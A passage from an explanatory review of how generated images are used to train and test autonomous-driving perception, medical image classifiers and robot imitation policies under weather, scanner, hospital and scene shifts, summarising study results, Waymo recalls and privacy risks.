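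The rate was much better for predicting the car's own path from its front camera. With 30,000 real clips and 90,000 generated ones, the average path error was 1.183, almost the same as the 1.182 reached with 50,000 real clips, so about 4.5 generated clips replaced one real clip. The generated clips also helped with rare situations. Adding enough of them to make up at most 2% of the training data reduced the error around pedestrians and other vulnerable road users from 0.774 to 0.692, while the error on ordinary driving barely changed.

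These results don't test a wholly missing condition. Rain and fog were uncommon in the training clips but not absent, and NVIDIA had adapted the generator on 20,000 hours of its own driving footage, selected for a mix of weather and light. Ren and colleagues didn't include a retrieval baseline, which would train the vision models on the bad-weather clips from that footage.

### When the target condition is missing altogether

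DIDEX, by Joshua Niemeijer, Manuel Schwonberg and colleagues (2023), is meant for users who have no images of the target domain. It starts with labelled street scenes from a simulator and uses a diffusion model with many prompts to make a varied "pseudo-target" set. It then applies unsupervised domain adaptation, treating the generated images as unlabelled photos of the target. Because the original labels aren't reused for the generated images, training suffers less when the generator moves a car.

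DIDEX beat the previous best methods on real street photos by an average of 3.8 points of mIoU when it started from scenes in the video game GTA V, and 11.8 points when it started from SYNTHIA, another simulated collection. However, its image generator was trained on real web photos, as in other text-to-image methods.

Adapting a generator to driving can destroy some of the knowledge that makes it useful for unseen weather. *FrozenDrive* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that adding trainable layers to Stable Diffusion made the camera views consistent with one another but weakened the model's response to the prompt "heavy snow". The paper's own system leaves all of Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged. A separate ControlNet supplies the map, the vehicle boxes and the depth. The existing attention layers, which let each part of an image draw on other parts, also receive features from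 the other cameras and the previous frame to keep the views consistent.

Jeong and colleagues used it on nuScenes, a driving collection with six cameras. They first trained SparseDrive, which detects objects and plans a path, on normal-weather scenes alone, then continued training while replacing some of these scenes with night or rain versions. Detection is measured in percent and planning error in metres. DriveArena and MagicDrive-V2 are earlier generators.

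| Source of night or rain images | Detection, night | Planning error, night | Detection, rain | Planning error, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 1.40 | 31.6 | 0.75 |
| Filters | 7.4 | 1.24 | 30.8 | 0.76 |
| DriveArena | 8.9 | 1.09 | 33.5 | 0.71 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 12.7 | 1.11 | 33.9 | 0.73 |
| FrozenDrive | 18.2 | 0.93 | 35.2 | 0.58 |

At night, training with FrozenDrive's images more than doubled the detection score reached with filters. On ACDC, by contrast, filters did as well as generated images. The vision models may explain part of the difference. REIN's large pretrained network already scored 57.8 at night without any night photos from ACDC, while SparseDrive almost completely failed at night and so had far more room to improve. The tasks and filters also differed.

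The evaluation used only 12 scenes per condition, which is about four minutes of driving at roughly 20 seconds per nuScenes scene. The training collection also contains 2,863 real night samples and 5,060 real rain samples, but the researchers didn't train SparseDrive on them for comparison, so we don't know how close FrozenDrive came to the results that real data would give.

The generator's ControlNet had been trained on night and rain images from nuScenes, so those conditions were new only to SparseDrive. Snow was new to both. FrozenDrive's snow images matched descriptions of snowy driving better than those of the earlier generators, with a CLIP score of 0.251 against 0.228 and 0.218, while real snow photos scored 0.271. These scores are weak evidence, because FrozenDrive's night images scored higher than real night photos (0.275 to 0.266). Jeong and colleagues didn't test a driving model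 in snow.

### When labels no longer match the picture

Diffusion models tend to make mistakes in crowded traffic, where labels matter most. They may merge two distant cars, drop a cyclist or turn a patch of glare into a vehicle. In one experiment by Shapiro and colleagues, the detector scored 29.9 when trained on clear ACDC photos and CARLA images. Adding versions restyled by ALDM, a diffusion model that follows a segmentation map, lowered the score to 20.6. The paper describes these restyled images as ALDM's raw output.

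To limit such damage, they blended each restyled image with the original CARLA image:

blended pixel = w × restyled pixel + (1 − w) × original pixel

The weight w depends on the label. It is 0.9 for buildings, trees and sky, 0.8 for the road, 0.3 for pedestrians and cyclists, and 0.1 for cars and traffic lights. A blended car is therefore 90% simulator image. This protects the label, but it gives the least realistic weather to the objects a detector has to find.

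FrozenDrive generated rare objects poorly even when given their boxes as input. A detector scored 38.6 on cars in its generated images, compared with 56.9 in real photos. For bicycles the scores were 9.2 and 36.1, and for construction vehicles 0.7 and 11.4. A "bicycle" label is of little use for training if the shape inside the box is unrecognisable. Giving rare objects more weight during the ControlNet's training raised the bicycle score from 1.9 to 9.2.

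*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem during the generator's training. An image editor removes the weather from the first frame of a real bad-weather video, and a video model carries the change through the rest of the clip. The generator learns to turn this artificial clear version back into the original, so its training targets always show real weather. It then helps to make more realistic clear versions for a further round of training.

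In a final stage, the translator gets a higher reward when lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians stay where they were. The segmentation model SAM 3 outlines these objects in the original and translated videos, and the reward is the overlap between the outlines. Average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Dense fog should hide some of the objects, so even a perfect translation into it would score below 1. Ning and colleagues therefore computed the reward on videos produced without a weather prompt, which mostly keep their original weather.

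A system can also score well on preserving a scene by changing very little. Wan2.1-VACE, a general video editor, preserved the scene's structure best in the researchers' comparison, but a vision-language model rated the realism of its bad weather only 2.2 out of 5, against 5.0 for RealWeather. The main experiments covered fog, rain and snow, with night shown only in examples. The researchers did not train a driving model on the translated videos, so they have not measured whether the better overlap improves driving.

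Cosmos-Drive-Dreams relies partly on a vision-language model to filter out clips with vanishing objects, distorted shapes and similar faults. The model rejected 3% of the clips. Its instructions cover visual faults but don't mention the labels, so a realistic-looking car in the wrong lane would probably pass.

### Changing lidar and radar along with the camera

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Weather affects each sensor differently. Wet surfaces return less of a laser pulse, and fog droplets scatter it. Radar works much better than a camera in fog. Darkness hardly affects lidar, which supplies its own light.

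If a user adds heavy rain only to the camera images in a recording, the lidar data still shows a dry street. A model trained on both would learn to rely on lidar and ignore the camera in heavy rain, but real rain leaves gaps in lidar data that the model has not seen in training. Radar, by contrast, still works in rain, so degrading it as much as the camera images would teach the model to rely on it too little.

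Ren and colleagues built a separate lidar generator that follows the same 3D layout and accepts a weather prompt. When the prompt specifies rain, more laser pulses fail to return in the generated scans. Adding the generator's output to 1,000 real clips raised a lidar detector's average score from 24.0 to 25.0, and adding it to 2,000 real clips raised the score from 28.9 to 29.7. Buses accounted for most of the improvement, while scores for cars fell slightly. The researchers reported no separate lidar results for rain and didn't test a detector that combines lidar with cameras, so they haven't measured the benefit of keeping lidar and camera data consistent.

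### Simulated weather and deployed cars

In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced the Waymo World Model, which generates matching camera and lidar data for driving scenes. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large set of videos, so it can simulate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a prompt, move other vehicles, or make the simulated car take a different route. Waymo's examples include a tornado, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded suburban street.

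Waymo presented the system as a simulator and a safety benchmark. The announcement doesn't mention using the images to train the cars' vision models, and evidence that they work for one purpose doesn't show that they work for the other. A training set can improve a model even if some of its images are bad, but a test has to make the car behave as it would in the real scene. A single unrealistic reflection could cause a false failure or make a dangerous situation too easy. The risk of a misleading result grows if the same generator supplies both training and test scenes. As the ImageNet experiments showed, a classifier trained on generated images can recognise nearly every new image from the same generator but hardly any real photos.

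Two months after the announcement, on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a real flood on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to The Next Web (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, states that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. No one was hurt. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. It first restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

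The filing gives no cause and doesn't mention simulation, so it isn't evidence that the world model failed. But being able to generate a flooded street didn't guarantee that the cars would handle one safely. Better training images of floods might not have helped, since the car had already detected the water.

A second recall concerned closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The filing says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. More varied training images could help with the first problem, but the second concerns how the software prioritises what the car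 detects. By June 29, all the driverless cars had new software meant to correct both problems.

The problem came back. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software again on November 6, but a few days later three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California banned the company's cars from its freeways and that Waymo issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo presumably tested the June and November updates before installing them, but any tests it ran didn't reveal that cars would still enter closed lanes.

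## Medical images for new scanners, new hospitals and rare conditions

A classifier trained on one hospital's images often does worse at another hospital because scanners and their settings differ in contrast, sharpness and noise, and laboratories stain tissue in different shades. The patients also differ, as do their diseases and how often those diseases occur together. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, about half of the patients with a partly collapsed lung also have fluid around the lungs. Most overlaps between diseases are much less common in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A classifier trained at Stanford could learn to treat fluid as a sign of collapse, which would cause errors at the NIH.

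*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that a change of scanner or site lowered performance in 11 of 14 tests, by an amount that depended on the type of scan. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), Chai, Chen and colleagues trained seven models to distinguish 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour on slides from one British hospital, then tested the models on 813 slides, most of them stained at other hospitals. All seven lost accuracy. A ResNet-50 fell from 82.1% to 46.6%, and UNI-v2, a large model pretrained on tissue images, fell from 93.9% to 84.2%. The scanner model was the same throughout, so the stain was probably a major cause, though the patients also differed.

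Adding 121 real slides from the mixed collection to the 835 training slides significantly improved four of the seven models. But such slides can be slow to obtain. Privacy rules and hospital procedures limit sharing, specialists have to label the images, and some diseases are rare everywhere.

Researchers use generated medical images to imitate scans from another scanner, add cases of rare diseases, or balance patient groups in the training data. Each use needs its own evidence, because a generator that imitates a scanner well may still produce poor images of a rare tumour.

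### Imitating another scanner

Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, generated versions of real X-rays and mammograms as if they came from a different scanner. Their generator, a type of variational autoencoder, encodes an image x as a set of numbers z, then decodes z for a named scanner. If μ is the decoder's output, s the original scanner and s′ the new one, their formula simplifies to

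new image = x + μ(z, s′) − μ(z, s)

The method reconstructs the image once for each scanner and adds the difference between the reconstructions to the original. Any detail that the reconstructions miss stays in the picture. This should help preserve small lesions, but some of the old scanner's noise may stay as well. A network trained to recognise scanners classified 94% of the new chest X-rays and 77% of the new mammograms as coming from the intended scanner.

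The researchers trained a network to give similar features to a real image and its version from another scanner, much as MixDiff does with a photo and its generated variation. They then fitted a classifier to labelled real images. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with a disease higher than a random patient without it (0.5 for guessing).

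On mammograms from Vietnam, which neither the generator nor the pretraining had used, the pairs raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 over ordinary SimCLR with 560 to 1,121 labelled images. The advantage shrank with more labels. On an outside pneumonia collection, a version built on DINOv2 gained 0.035 with 2,158 labelled images and 0.011 with all of them. In both cases the labelled images came from the outside collection, so the method reduced the need for local labels but didn't remove it.

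The gains were largest for scanners that were rare in the training data. One scanner model had produced 90% of the American mammograms, and the generated versions gave every scanner an equal share. Balance alone wasn't enough, because adding the same generated images without pairing them gave unstable gains. Without pairing, a simple classifier could still identify the scanner from the network's features 87% of the time, compared with 85% for ordinary SimCLR and 68% with pairing.

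This generator can imitate a scanner only if it has trained on images from that scanner, though those images need no disease labels. A hospital can also translate its images at the time of diagnosis. *A High-Resolution Digital Pathological Image Staining Style Transfer Model* describes tests in which a GAN converts slide images from one centre to match another centre's stain before classification. That avoids retraining the classifier, but any mistake by the GAN alters the image used to diagnose a patient.

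### Tests on tissue, X-rays and skin

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image. They kept each disease at its original frequency in the generated images. Where they controlled for the hospital or patient group, they generated equal numbers of images for each hospital or group. The gains in the table are relative to a baseline classifier trained on real images.

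| Task | Target images used to train the generator | Generated share of classifier's training images | Gain on the shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph-node tissue | None | 50% | 48.5% in accuracy |
| Five findings on chest X-rays | None | 100% | 5.2% in average AUROC |
| Three high-risk skin conditions | Unlabelled | 75% | 63.5% in share of cases found |

The gain on tissue images is much smaller against a better baseline. The best version, which also applied random colour changes to the generated images, improved accuracy by 48.5% over a classifier trained without any augmentation, but by only 3.2% over one trained on real images with colour changes. Colour changes alone must therefore have improved accuracy by about 44%, and they take very little computation.

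The chest X-ray result is harder to explain. The generator and the classifier were trained only on Stanford images and the test used NIH images, so the generated images couldn't have given the classifier information about the NIH data. Ktena and colleagues think the generated images act as regularisation, which makes a classifier less likely to rely on accidental details of its training set. The generator was also trained on X-rays with uncertain diagnoses, which the researchers excluded from the real images used to train the classifier. Longer training wasn't the cause, because all the methods used the same number of training steps.

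The skin generator had unlabelled images from the target, a collection of Australian photos. The 63.5% gain also comes from the most unbalanced version of the experiment, which had at most 100 training images of the less common sex. That sex was over-represented in the Australian test, so balancing the training data helped especially there. On images from the original source, the gain was 27.3%.

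### RoentGen-v2 and half a million chest X-rays

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using generated images in training. Its generator, RoentGen-v2, is Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on about 67,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Each prompt gives the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings.

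For every report in the training set, the researchers wrote eight prompts, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Existing classifiers checked that each image matched the requested sex, race and age, and the system retried failed prompts up to three times. It kept 565,154 images and dropped 9.4% of the prompts, almost always because the images failed the race check. These checks didn't cover disease. In a separate test, a disease classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on generated images and 0.88 on real ones, so some generated images probably didn't show the right findings.

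The table shows AUROC for a DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, averaged over seven findings and "no finding". The last column is for a network trained on generated images and then on real ones.

| Test images | Real only | Real and generated, mixed | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, same hospital | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stanford (CheXpert) | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
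| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Spain (PadChest) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Vietnam (VinDr) | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing raised the average score across the four outside collections by 0.024 over real images alone, and pretraining raised it by 0.050. The benefit of mixing levelled off at about 300,000 generated images. A network trained only on generated images scored 0.756 in Boston, slightly below the real-data baseline, but 0.753 in Spain, as good as mixing.

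After pretraining, fewer than 10,000 real images were enough to match the baseline trained on all 66,000. The project as a whole still relied on more real data than that, because the generator had learned from the full set of Boston X-rays and the prompts for the generated images came from the radiologists' reports on them. The finding could be more useful to a second hospital that downloads the generated images and has few labelled X-rays of its own. Moroianu and colleagues didn't test that case, since they fine-tuned only on Boston images.

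The comparison also lacks some baselines. The described training recipe includes no random augmentation, which might have raised the scores of models trained only on real images. The comparison includes no model pretrained on real X-rays from another hospital, although several large collections are public.

Pretraining also reduced the gap between patient groups in how often the classifier wrongly reported "no finding", by 19.3% on average. But in Spain, the difference in AUROC between the best-scoring and worst-scoring combinations of age and sex grew by 6.8%.

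### Why the order of training may matter

In the largest mixture, generated images outnumbered real ones by more than eight to one, so they dominated training until the end. When a network is instead pretrained on generated images, the final updates come only from real ones. These updates can correct some of what the network learned from wrong findings or unrealistic texture in the generated images, while the network keeps what it learned from their variety.

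Training on generated and real images in separate stages also makes it harder for a network to learn a different rule for each, a problem that Qraitem and colleagues described for misleading backgrounds.

The X-ray networks differed in more than the order of their training. The pretrained network started from random weights, while the others started from ImageNet weights. It also had two rounds of training, each of which could run for many passes through its data. The experiment shows that the whole training procedure worked better, but not how much of the gain came from the order.

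### Rare combinations of patient traits

In the Boston collection, the rarest combinations of age group, sex and race have only 47 to 92 training images each, from 26 to 48 patients. Some of these combinations may have no images of a particular disease. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tried to build such combinations from more common parts.

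RoentGen-v2 puts the patient's traits and the medical findings in the same prompt. CompDiff instead encodes age, sex and race separately and gives the generator one vector for each, plus a fourth for the combination. During training, small extra networks have to recover the traits from these vectors, so that the information reaches the generator. CompDiff can then learn the effect of age from one group of patients and the effect of sex from another.

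To test this, the researchers removed eight combinations from one version of the training data and eight others from a second version. They measured the distance between generated and real images of each missing combination, using FID computed from a network trained on medical scans. CompDiff had the lowest average distance across all 16 combinations. It beat RoentGen-v2 by 2.4 points (95% interval 1.0 to 3.7). It also led FairDiffusion, which weights patient groups differently in training, by 1.2 points, but the interval included zero.

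Two radiologists, who didn't know where the images came from, rated images of the missing combinations for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.17 for CompDiff, 4.13 for FairDiffusion, 2.36 for RoentGen-v2 and 4.92 for real images.

The gains for classifiers were small. Networks trained only on CompDiff images had an average AUROC of 0.796 in Boston and 0.736 at Stanford, compared with 0.785 and 0.728 for RoentGen-v2 images. When the researchers pretrained on generated images and then fine-tuned on real ones, CompDiff did better in 40 of 48 set-ups at each hospital. They found no consistent advantage when they mixed generated and real images. These results compare the two generators with each other. They don't compare generated images with a real-data baseline or isolate the combinations missing from the generator's training data.

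*CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the causes of unequal results between patient groups. A trait such as race or age can be linked to differences in normal anatomy, in how a disease looks, in how many patients from the group the collection includes, and in which diseases those patients have. The method generates four kinds of image. Two start from noise, with a prompt that gives either the disease alone or the disease and the patient's traits. The other two edit a real image, changing either the traits or the disease. To keep the patient's anatomy in these edits, the method first adjusts the empty-prompt input used in guidance until the generator reproduces the original image, then changes the prompt.

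The researchers trained on 14,138 Stanford X-rays and as many generated ones, then tested on 8,347 X-rays from Boston. CIPHER reduced the largest AUROC gap between age groups by 0.038 (35.8%) and between racial groups by 0.028 (43.7%), compared with adding images generated from disease prompts alone. Average AUROC rose by only 0.001, so the gaps may have narrowed partly because scores fell in the best-performing groups.

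A strength of the study is that it measured these gaps at a second hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that removing demographic shortcuts from a classifier made it fairer on images from its original source but not on shifted data. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that the image features linked to recorded race may reflect the hospital, its equipment or its treatment patterns. A generator that learns those features could reproduce patterns specific to one hospital along with the patients' anatomy.

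There is less evidence for rare diseases. Ktena et al. and Moroianu et al. both kept diseases at their original frequencies, so neither study tested the effect of adding many generated cases of an uncommon disease. In the skin-lesion study described earlier, selecting generated images by FID didn't help with the rarest type.

### Invented or missing lesions

Some errors are obvious. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an image from an earlier method that was meant to contain a skin lesion but has cartilage-like folds resembling an ear. Wrong findings in an otherwise realistic image are harder to notice. In the CompDiff study, the radiologists also rated how well each image matched its medical description, from −2 to +2. CompDiff averaged 0.47, and the other two generators averaged about zero. Real images averaged only 0.75, partly because a single X-ray can't confirm a phrase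 such as "larger than before".

Dermatologists judged only half of the skin images that Ktena and colleagues generated good enough for a diagnosis. The dermatologists' first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% another group achieved on real photos.

Experts can also prefer a generated image to a real one. Li and colleagues showed experts one of each and asked which better matched the features of a disease. The experts chose the generated image in 85% of skin comparisons, 55% of X-ray comparisons and 25% of brain-scan comparisons. They may have preferred the generated skin images because these showed unusually typical lesions, which are easy to recognise but less useful for training.

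Translating images from one scanner's style to another's can erase signs of disease. Suppose 40% of the images from the first scanner show tumours, but only 10% of those from the second do. A GAN trained on these unmatched sets can make its output look more like the second scanner's images by removing tumours, just as a day-to-night translator can add headlights to an empty road. If the translated images keep their "tumour" labels, a classifier trained on them learns to report tumours in healthy tissue. Using sets with similar disease rates makes this less likely, but a specialist still has to check a sample of the translated images.

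### Copies of real patients

A generator can also reproduce a training image almost exactly, which could reveal a patient's scan to anyone who has the generator or its images.

Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, inserted an artificial mark into a small number of training images and looked for it in the generated images. Ideally, the generators would have learned the mark as a feature that any patient could have, but they either never produced it or copied the whole training image containing it. Unusual prompts made copying more likely, while common prompts tended to suppress the mark.

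This is a particular problem when balancing patient groups or adding rare diseases, because both require unusual prompts. A request for an 80-year-old patient from a small group with an uncommon disease may match only one person in the training data. CompDiff's results are more encouraging, but its task was easier in one respect, because each missing combination consisted of familiar traits, while the artificial mark did not.

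Differential privacy, a training method, can formally guarantee a limit on any one patient's influence on the generator. Dombrowski and Kainz note that it usually makes the images worse and that researchers have not yet shown it to work at scale on high-resolution images. Without such a guarantee, a hospital can search generated scans for near-copies of training scans before sharing them, but finding none doesn't prove that the generator can't produce them.

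### Testing on generated patients

Generated images can also serve as test data for groups with too few real patients. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated one classifier's AUROC for each of 27 combinations of traits, using either images generated by CompDiff or a small set of real images, and compared the estimates with results from a larger set of real images. For the nine rarest combinations, which had only 6 to 47 images each in the small real set, the average error was 0.023 with CompDiff images and 0.074 with the small real set. For the nine most common, the small real set was more accurate, with an error of 0.010 against 0.038.

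Generated patients were less reliable for estimating missed diagnoses than for estimating overall performance. The estimate of overall AUROC was off by only 0.010, but the estimate of how often the classifier wrongly reported "no finding" was off by 0.097. A hospital would need to know that rate to decide whether a classifier is safe.

A test on artificial hospitals can also miss the difference that makes a classifier fail on real ones. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) created five "virtual centres" by recolouring tissue images with a fixed formula rather than a learned generator. Their classifier had an average AUROC of 0.906 on centres left out of training. On real images from 150 patients at other institutions, neither it nor any other method they tried did better than chance. They attribute the failure to the scale of the real images, which showed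 a different field of view, whereas the virtual centres differed only in colour.

Ktena, Moroianu, Ibrahim, Jia and their colleagues tested classifiers on stored images, not in prospective clinical studies. In a prospective study, researchers would run the classifier on new patients as they arrive and compare its results with later diagnoses. They could also measure whether doctors who use the classifier make better decisions, which an AUROC on old X-rays doesn't measure. Ktena and colleagues advise hospitals to keep collecting and labelling real images, and to use real data, ideally from outside the main source, to test any classifier trained on generated images.

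## New scenes and viewpoints for robot training

Many robots learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, such as picking up a cup, while cameras film the scene and the robot logs its own movements. The recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of pairs

(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)

where oₜ is the set of camera images at step t and aₜ is the action taken there, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. Training fits a policy, a network that predicts aₜ from oₜ. The recorded actions are the labels, as class names are in image classification.

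A robot policy can fail at a task it has learned when only the scene changes. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a policy pretrained on a broad range of data, on 1,793 demonstrations of three tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 66.7% of trials in the original set-up but only 18.0% with unrelated objects on the table.

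### Which edits keep the recorded action correct

Suppose a demonstration shows a robot arm picking up a cup from a white tablecloth. If a generator turns the cloth blue in every frame, the gripper still has to go to the same point and close by the same amount, so the recorded actions remain correct. But if the edited frames show the cup 5 cm farther to the right, the recorded actions close the gripper 5 cm to the left of the cup, and a policy trained on those frames learns to miss it.

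Other edits can make the recorded movement unsuitable for the new scene. A vase added at the back of the table is harmless, but the arm would hit one added in its path. A wider mug may need a wider grip. A new tablecloth could be more slippery than the old one, which the recorded movement doesn't allow for. Chen, Kiami and colleagues (2023), in *GenAug*, assume that the same action still works, because their system doesn't account for friction, material or deformation.

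### Repainting one frame at a time

GenAug starts from masks that a person draws around the object to pick up and the place to put it. A diffusion model guided by a depth map then repaints either the object within its outline or everything around it. To replace a basket with a bucket, the system first renders a 3D model of a bucket from the camera's position, then paints over it. It removes any added object that overlaps the target in the image. The robot uses a suction gripper that works from above, which also makes the edits safer because it depends less on an object's exact shape.

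To test GenAug, the researchers recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks in one room and edited each demonstration 100 times with an image generator. The robot then succeeded in 85% of 100 trials in new surroundings, but in only 45% when it had to pick up a new kind of object. The researchers also compared policies trained with and without the generated images. They did this on a computer, by checking whether each policy chose the right points for picking up and putting down objects. GenAug raised the score on this test from 38% to 80% in new surroundings.

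*Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes ROSIE, a Google system that automatically finds the regions of an image to edit. A detector outlines the tabletop, the robot arm and the target object in every frame, and inpainting changes only the tabletop. After training on images with generated tablecloths and sinks, the robot picked up cans against new backgrounds in 71% of 80 trials, compared with 33% before.

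ROSIE also edited images of an open drawer to show a metal sink instead. Lowering a can into a sink takes much the same movement as lowering it into a drawer, so the recorded actions still applied. After training on the edited images, the robot put cans into a real sink in 6 of 10 trials, while the original policy never succeeded. Adding extra cola cans to the table in the images helped much less, raising success from 33% to 37%, or one more success in 27 trials.

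Generated clutter also helped a vision model that judges whether the robot has finished its task. The model's F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.57 on drawers containing unfamiliar objects and stayed at 0.66 on ordinary drawers.

*RoboEngine* (2025) lets users do this kind of editing with a few lines of code. One model outlines the robot, another outlines the objects named in the instruction, and a diffusion model draws a new background around them.

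Any of these systems can harm training if the mask is wrong. If the mask misses a cup, the generator paints over it and the policy learns to grasp empty space. In *RoboAug*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mask quality on two tasks. The success rate was 55% with masks from an automatic detector and 75% with masks annotated in every frame. Their method reached 68% with only one annotated frame per task.

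### Keeping frames and cameras consistent

Editing each video frame separately can give a tablecloth stripes in one frame and dots in the next. Robots often have a wrist camera as well as fixed cameras, and editing each camera's images separately may make the tablecloth differ between views.

Augmentron avoids this by generating the scene only once. It removes the robot and task objects from a sample of frames and takes the median of each remaining pixel, which gives a picture of the nearly empty workspace. An image generator redraws that picture and also produces six views of a surrounding room. The system then uses each camera's recorded position to project these images into every frame, and pastes the original robot and objects on top.

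*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extracts the edges from every frame and has a video model redraw the whole video along them with new colours and materials. A language model rewrites the instruction to match, so "black bowl" becomes "red metal bowl". The recorded actions stay the same, but outlines can drift a little because the video model doesn't copy any original pixels.

It isn't clear how much consistency across images matters. Yu and colleagues noticed no loss from editing frames separately, at least with their policy, and RoboAug improved results even though it chooses a new background description for each image. Tandon and colleagues didn't test consistency separately from the other parts of their system.

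### Results with new backgrounds, objects and colours

RoboAug added 250 generated demonstrations to 50 real ones for each task. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested it on three robots with five tasks each, under combinations of three unseen backgrounds, four kinds of lighting and three distracting objects. They ran 20 trials per configuration, and more than 35,000 in the whole study. The table shows average success rates in percent.

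| Added demonstrations | UR-5e arm | AgileX, two arms | Tian Gong 2.0 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 16 | 19 |
| RoboEngine, random textures | 18 | 26 | 30 |
| RoboEngine, generated backgrounds | 25 | 32 | 38 |
| GenAug | 31 | 34 | 42 |
| RoboAug | 47 | 60 | 67 |

Some of RoboAug's lead comes from an extra training objective that makes the network give similar features to the same object in different images. On three of the tasks, average success was 13% with neither generated images nor this objective, 21% with the objective alone, 46% with RoboAug's images alone and 56% with both. GenAug's images alone gave 34%, so RoboAug's images did better even without the objective. On a bowl-stacking task, three to eight generated demonstrations per real one worked well, but success fell quickly above fifteen.

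In Augmentron's main experiment, Tandon and colleagues replaced the images in half of the real demonstrations with edited versions. They kept the amount of data and training fixed, which makes the results easier to interpret. Success rose even in the original set-up, from 66.7% to 76.7%. With unfamiliar objects on the table, it rose from 18.0% to 45.3%, recovering 27 of the 49 points lost relative to the original set-up. On a reflective steel surface instead of a wooden one, it rose from 50.7% to 67.3%. Each figure comes from 150 trials, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the two larger gains. But the researchers trained only one policy per task and method, and a second training run might give a different result.

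In ReShoot's tests, Kim and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of four tasks with black objects and generated seven recoloured versions of each. With objects in new colours, the policy trained only on the recordings failed in all 40 trials, while the policy trained on both the recordings and the recoloured versions succeeded in 19. With black objects, the two policies succeeded in 21 and 23 trials, respectively.

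On another robot, all 43 demonstrations showed a red cube. With a red and a blue cube on the table and an instruction to pick the blue one, success rose from 0 of 21 trials to 9 of 21. The original policy had never needed to use the colour word, so part of this gain probably comes from the rewritten instructions. With the original red cube, success fell from 14 of 20 trials to 10 of 20, though that difference could be chance.

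The generated videos were a poor replacement for recordings. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, the success rate was 96.9% with recordings, 96.5% with an equal mixture of the two, and 77.0% with generated videos alone. On a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, the mixture did better than recordings alone, with 85.5% compared to 82.3%.

### Why a new camera position needs 3D structure

Moving a camera doesn't move the cup relative to the robot, so the recorded actions stay correct as long as they are expressed in the robot's own coordinates. The difficulty lies in drawing the new view. If a camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at depth z shifts in the image by about

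f · b / z pixels

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 600 and a move of 10 cm, a cup half a metre away shifts by 120 pixels and a wall three metres away by only 20. An editor that slides the whole picture by one amount puts the cup in the wrong place relative to the table. The move also reveals surfaces that the original camera never filmed, and the generator has to invent them.

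VISTA, a system described in *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* (2024), generates new views from a single image using a model that has learned 3D structure from large datasets. It often fails when the new viewpoint is very different from the original, and the user has to choose a range of viewpoints that covers those the robot will encounter.

*CRAFT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the scene in a simulator from 3D models of the robot and objects, and adds extra cameras. It renders the task, extracts the edges, and uses a video model to turn them into realistic footage. It combines up to four camera views in one picture so that the model generates them together.

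The tests covered three two-armed tasks with 20 trials each, and the table gives total successes out of 60. The earlier method in the third results column depends on what was changed: VISTA for the camera, RoboEngine for the background, and random colour changes for lighting and object colour.

| What changed | Real demonstrations only | CRAFT, new object positions only | Earlier method | CRAFT, full |
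|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 11 | 25 | 28 | 55 |
| Background | 4 | 12 | 15 | 43 |
| Lighting | 4 | 10 | 30 | 43 |
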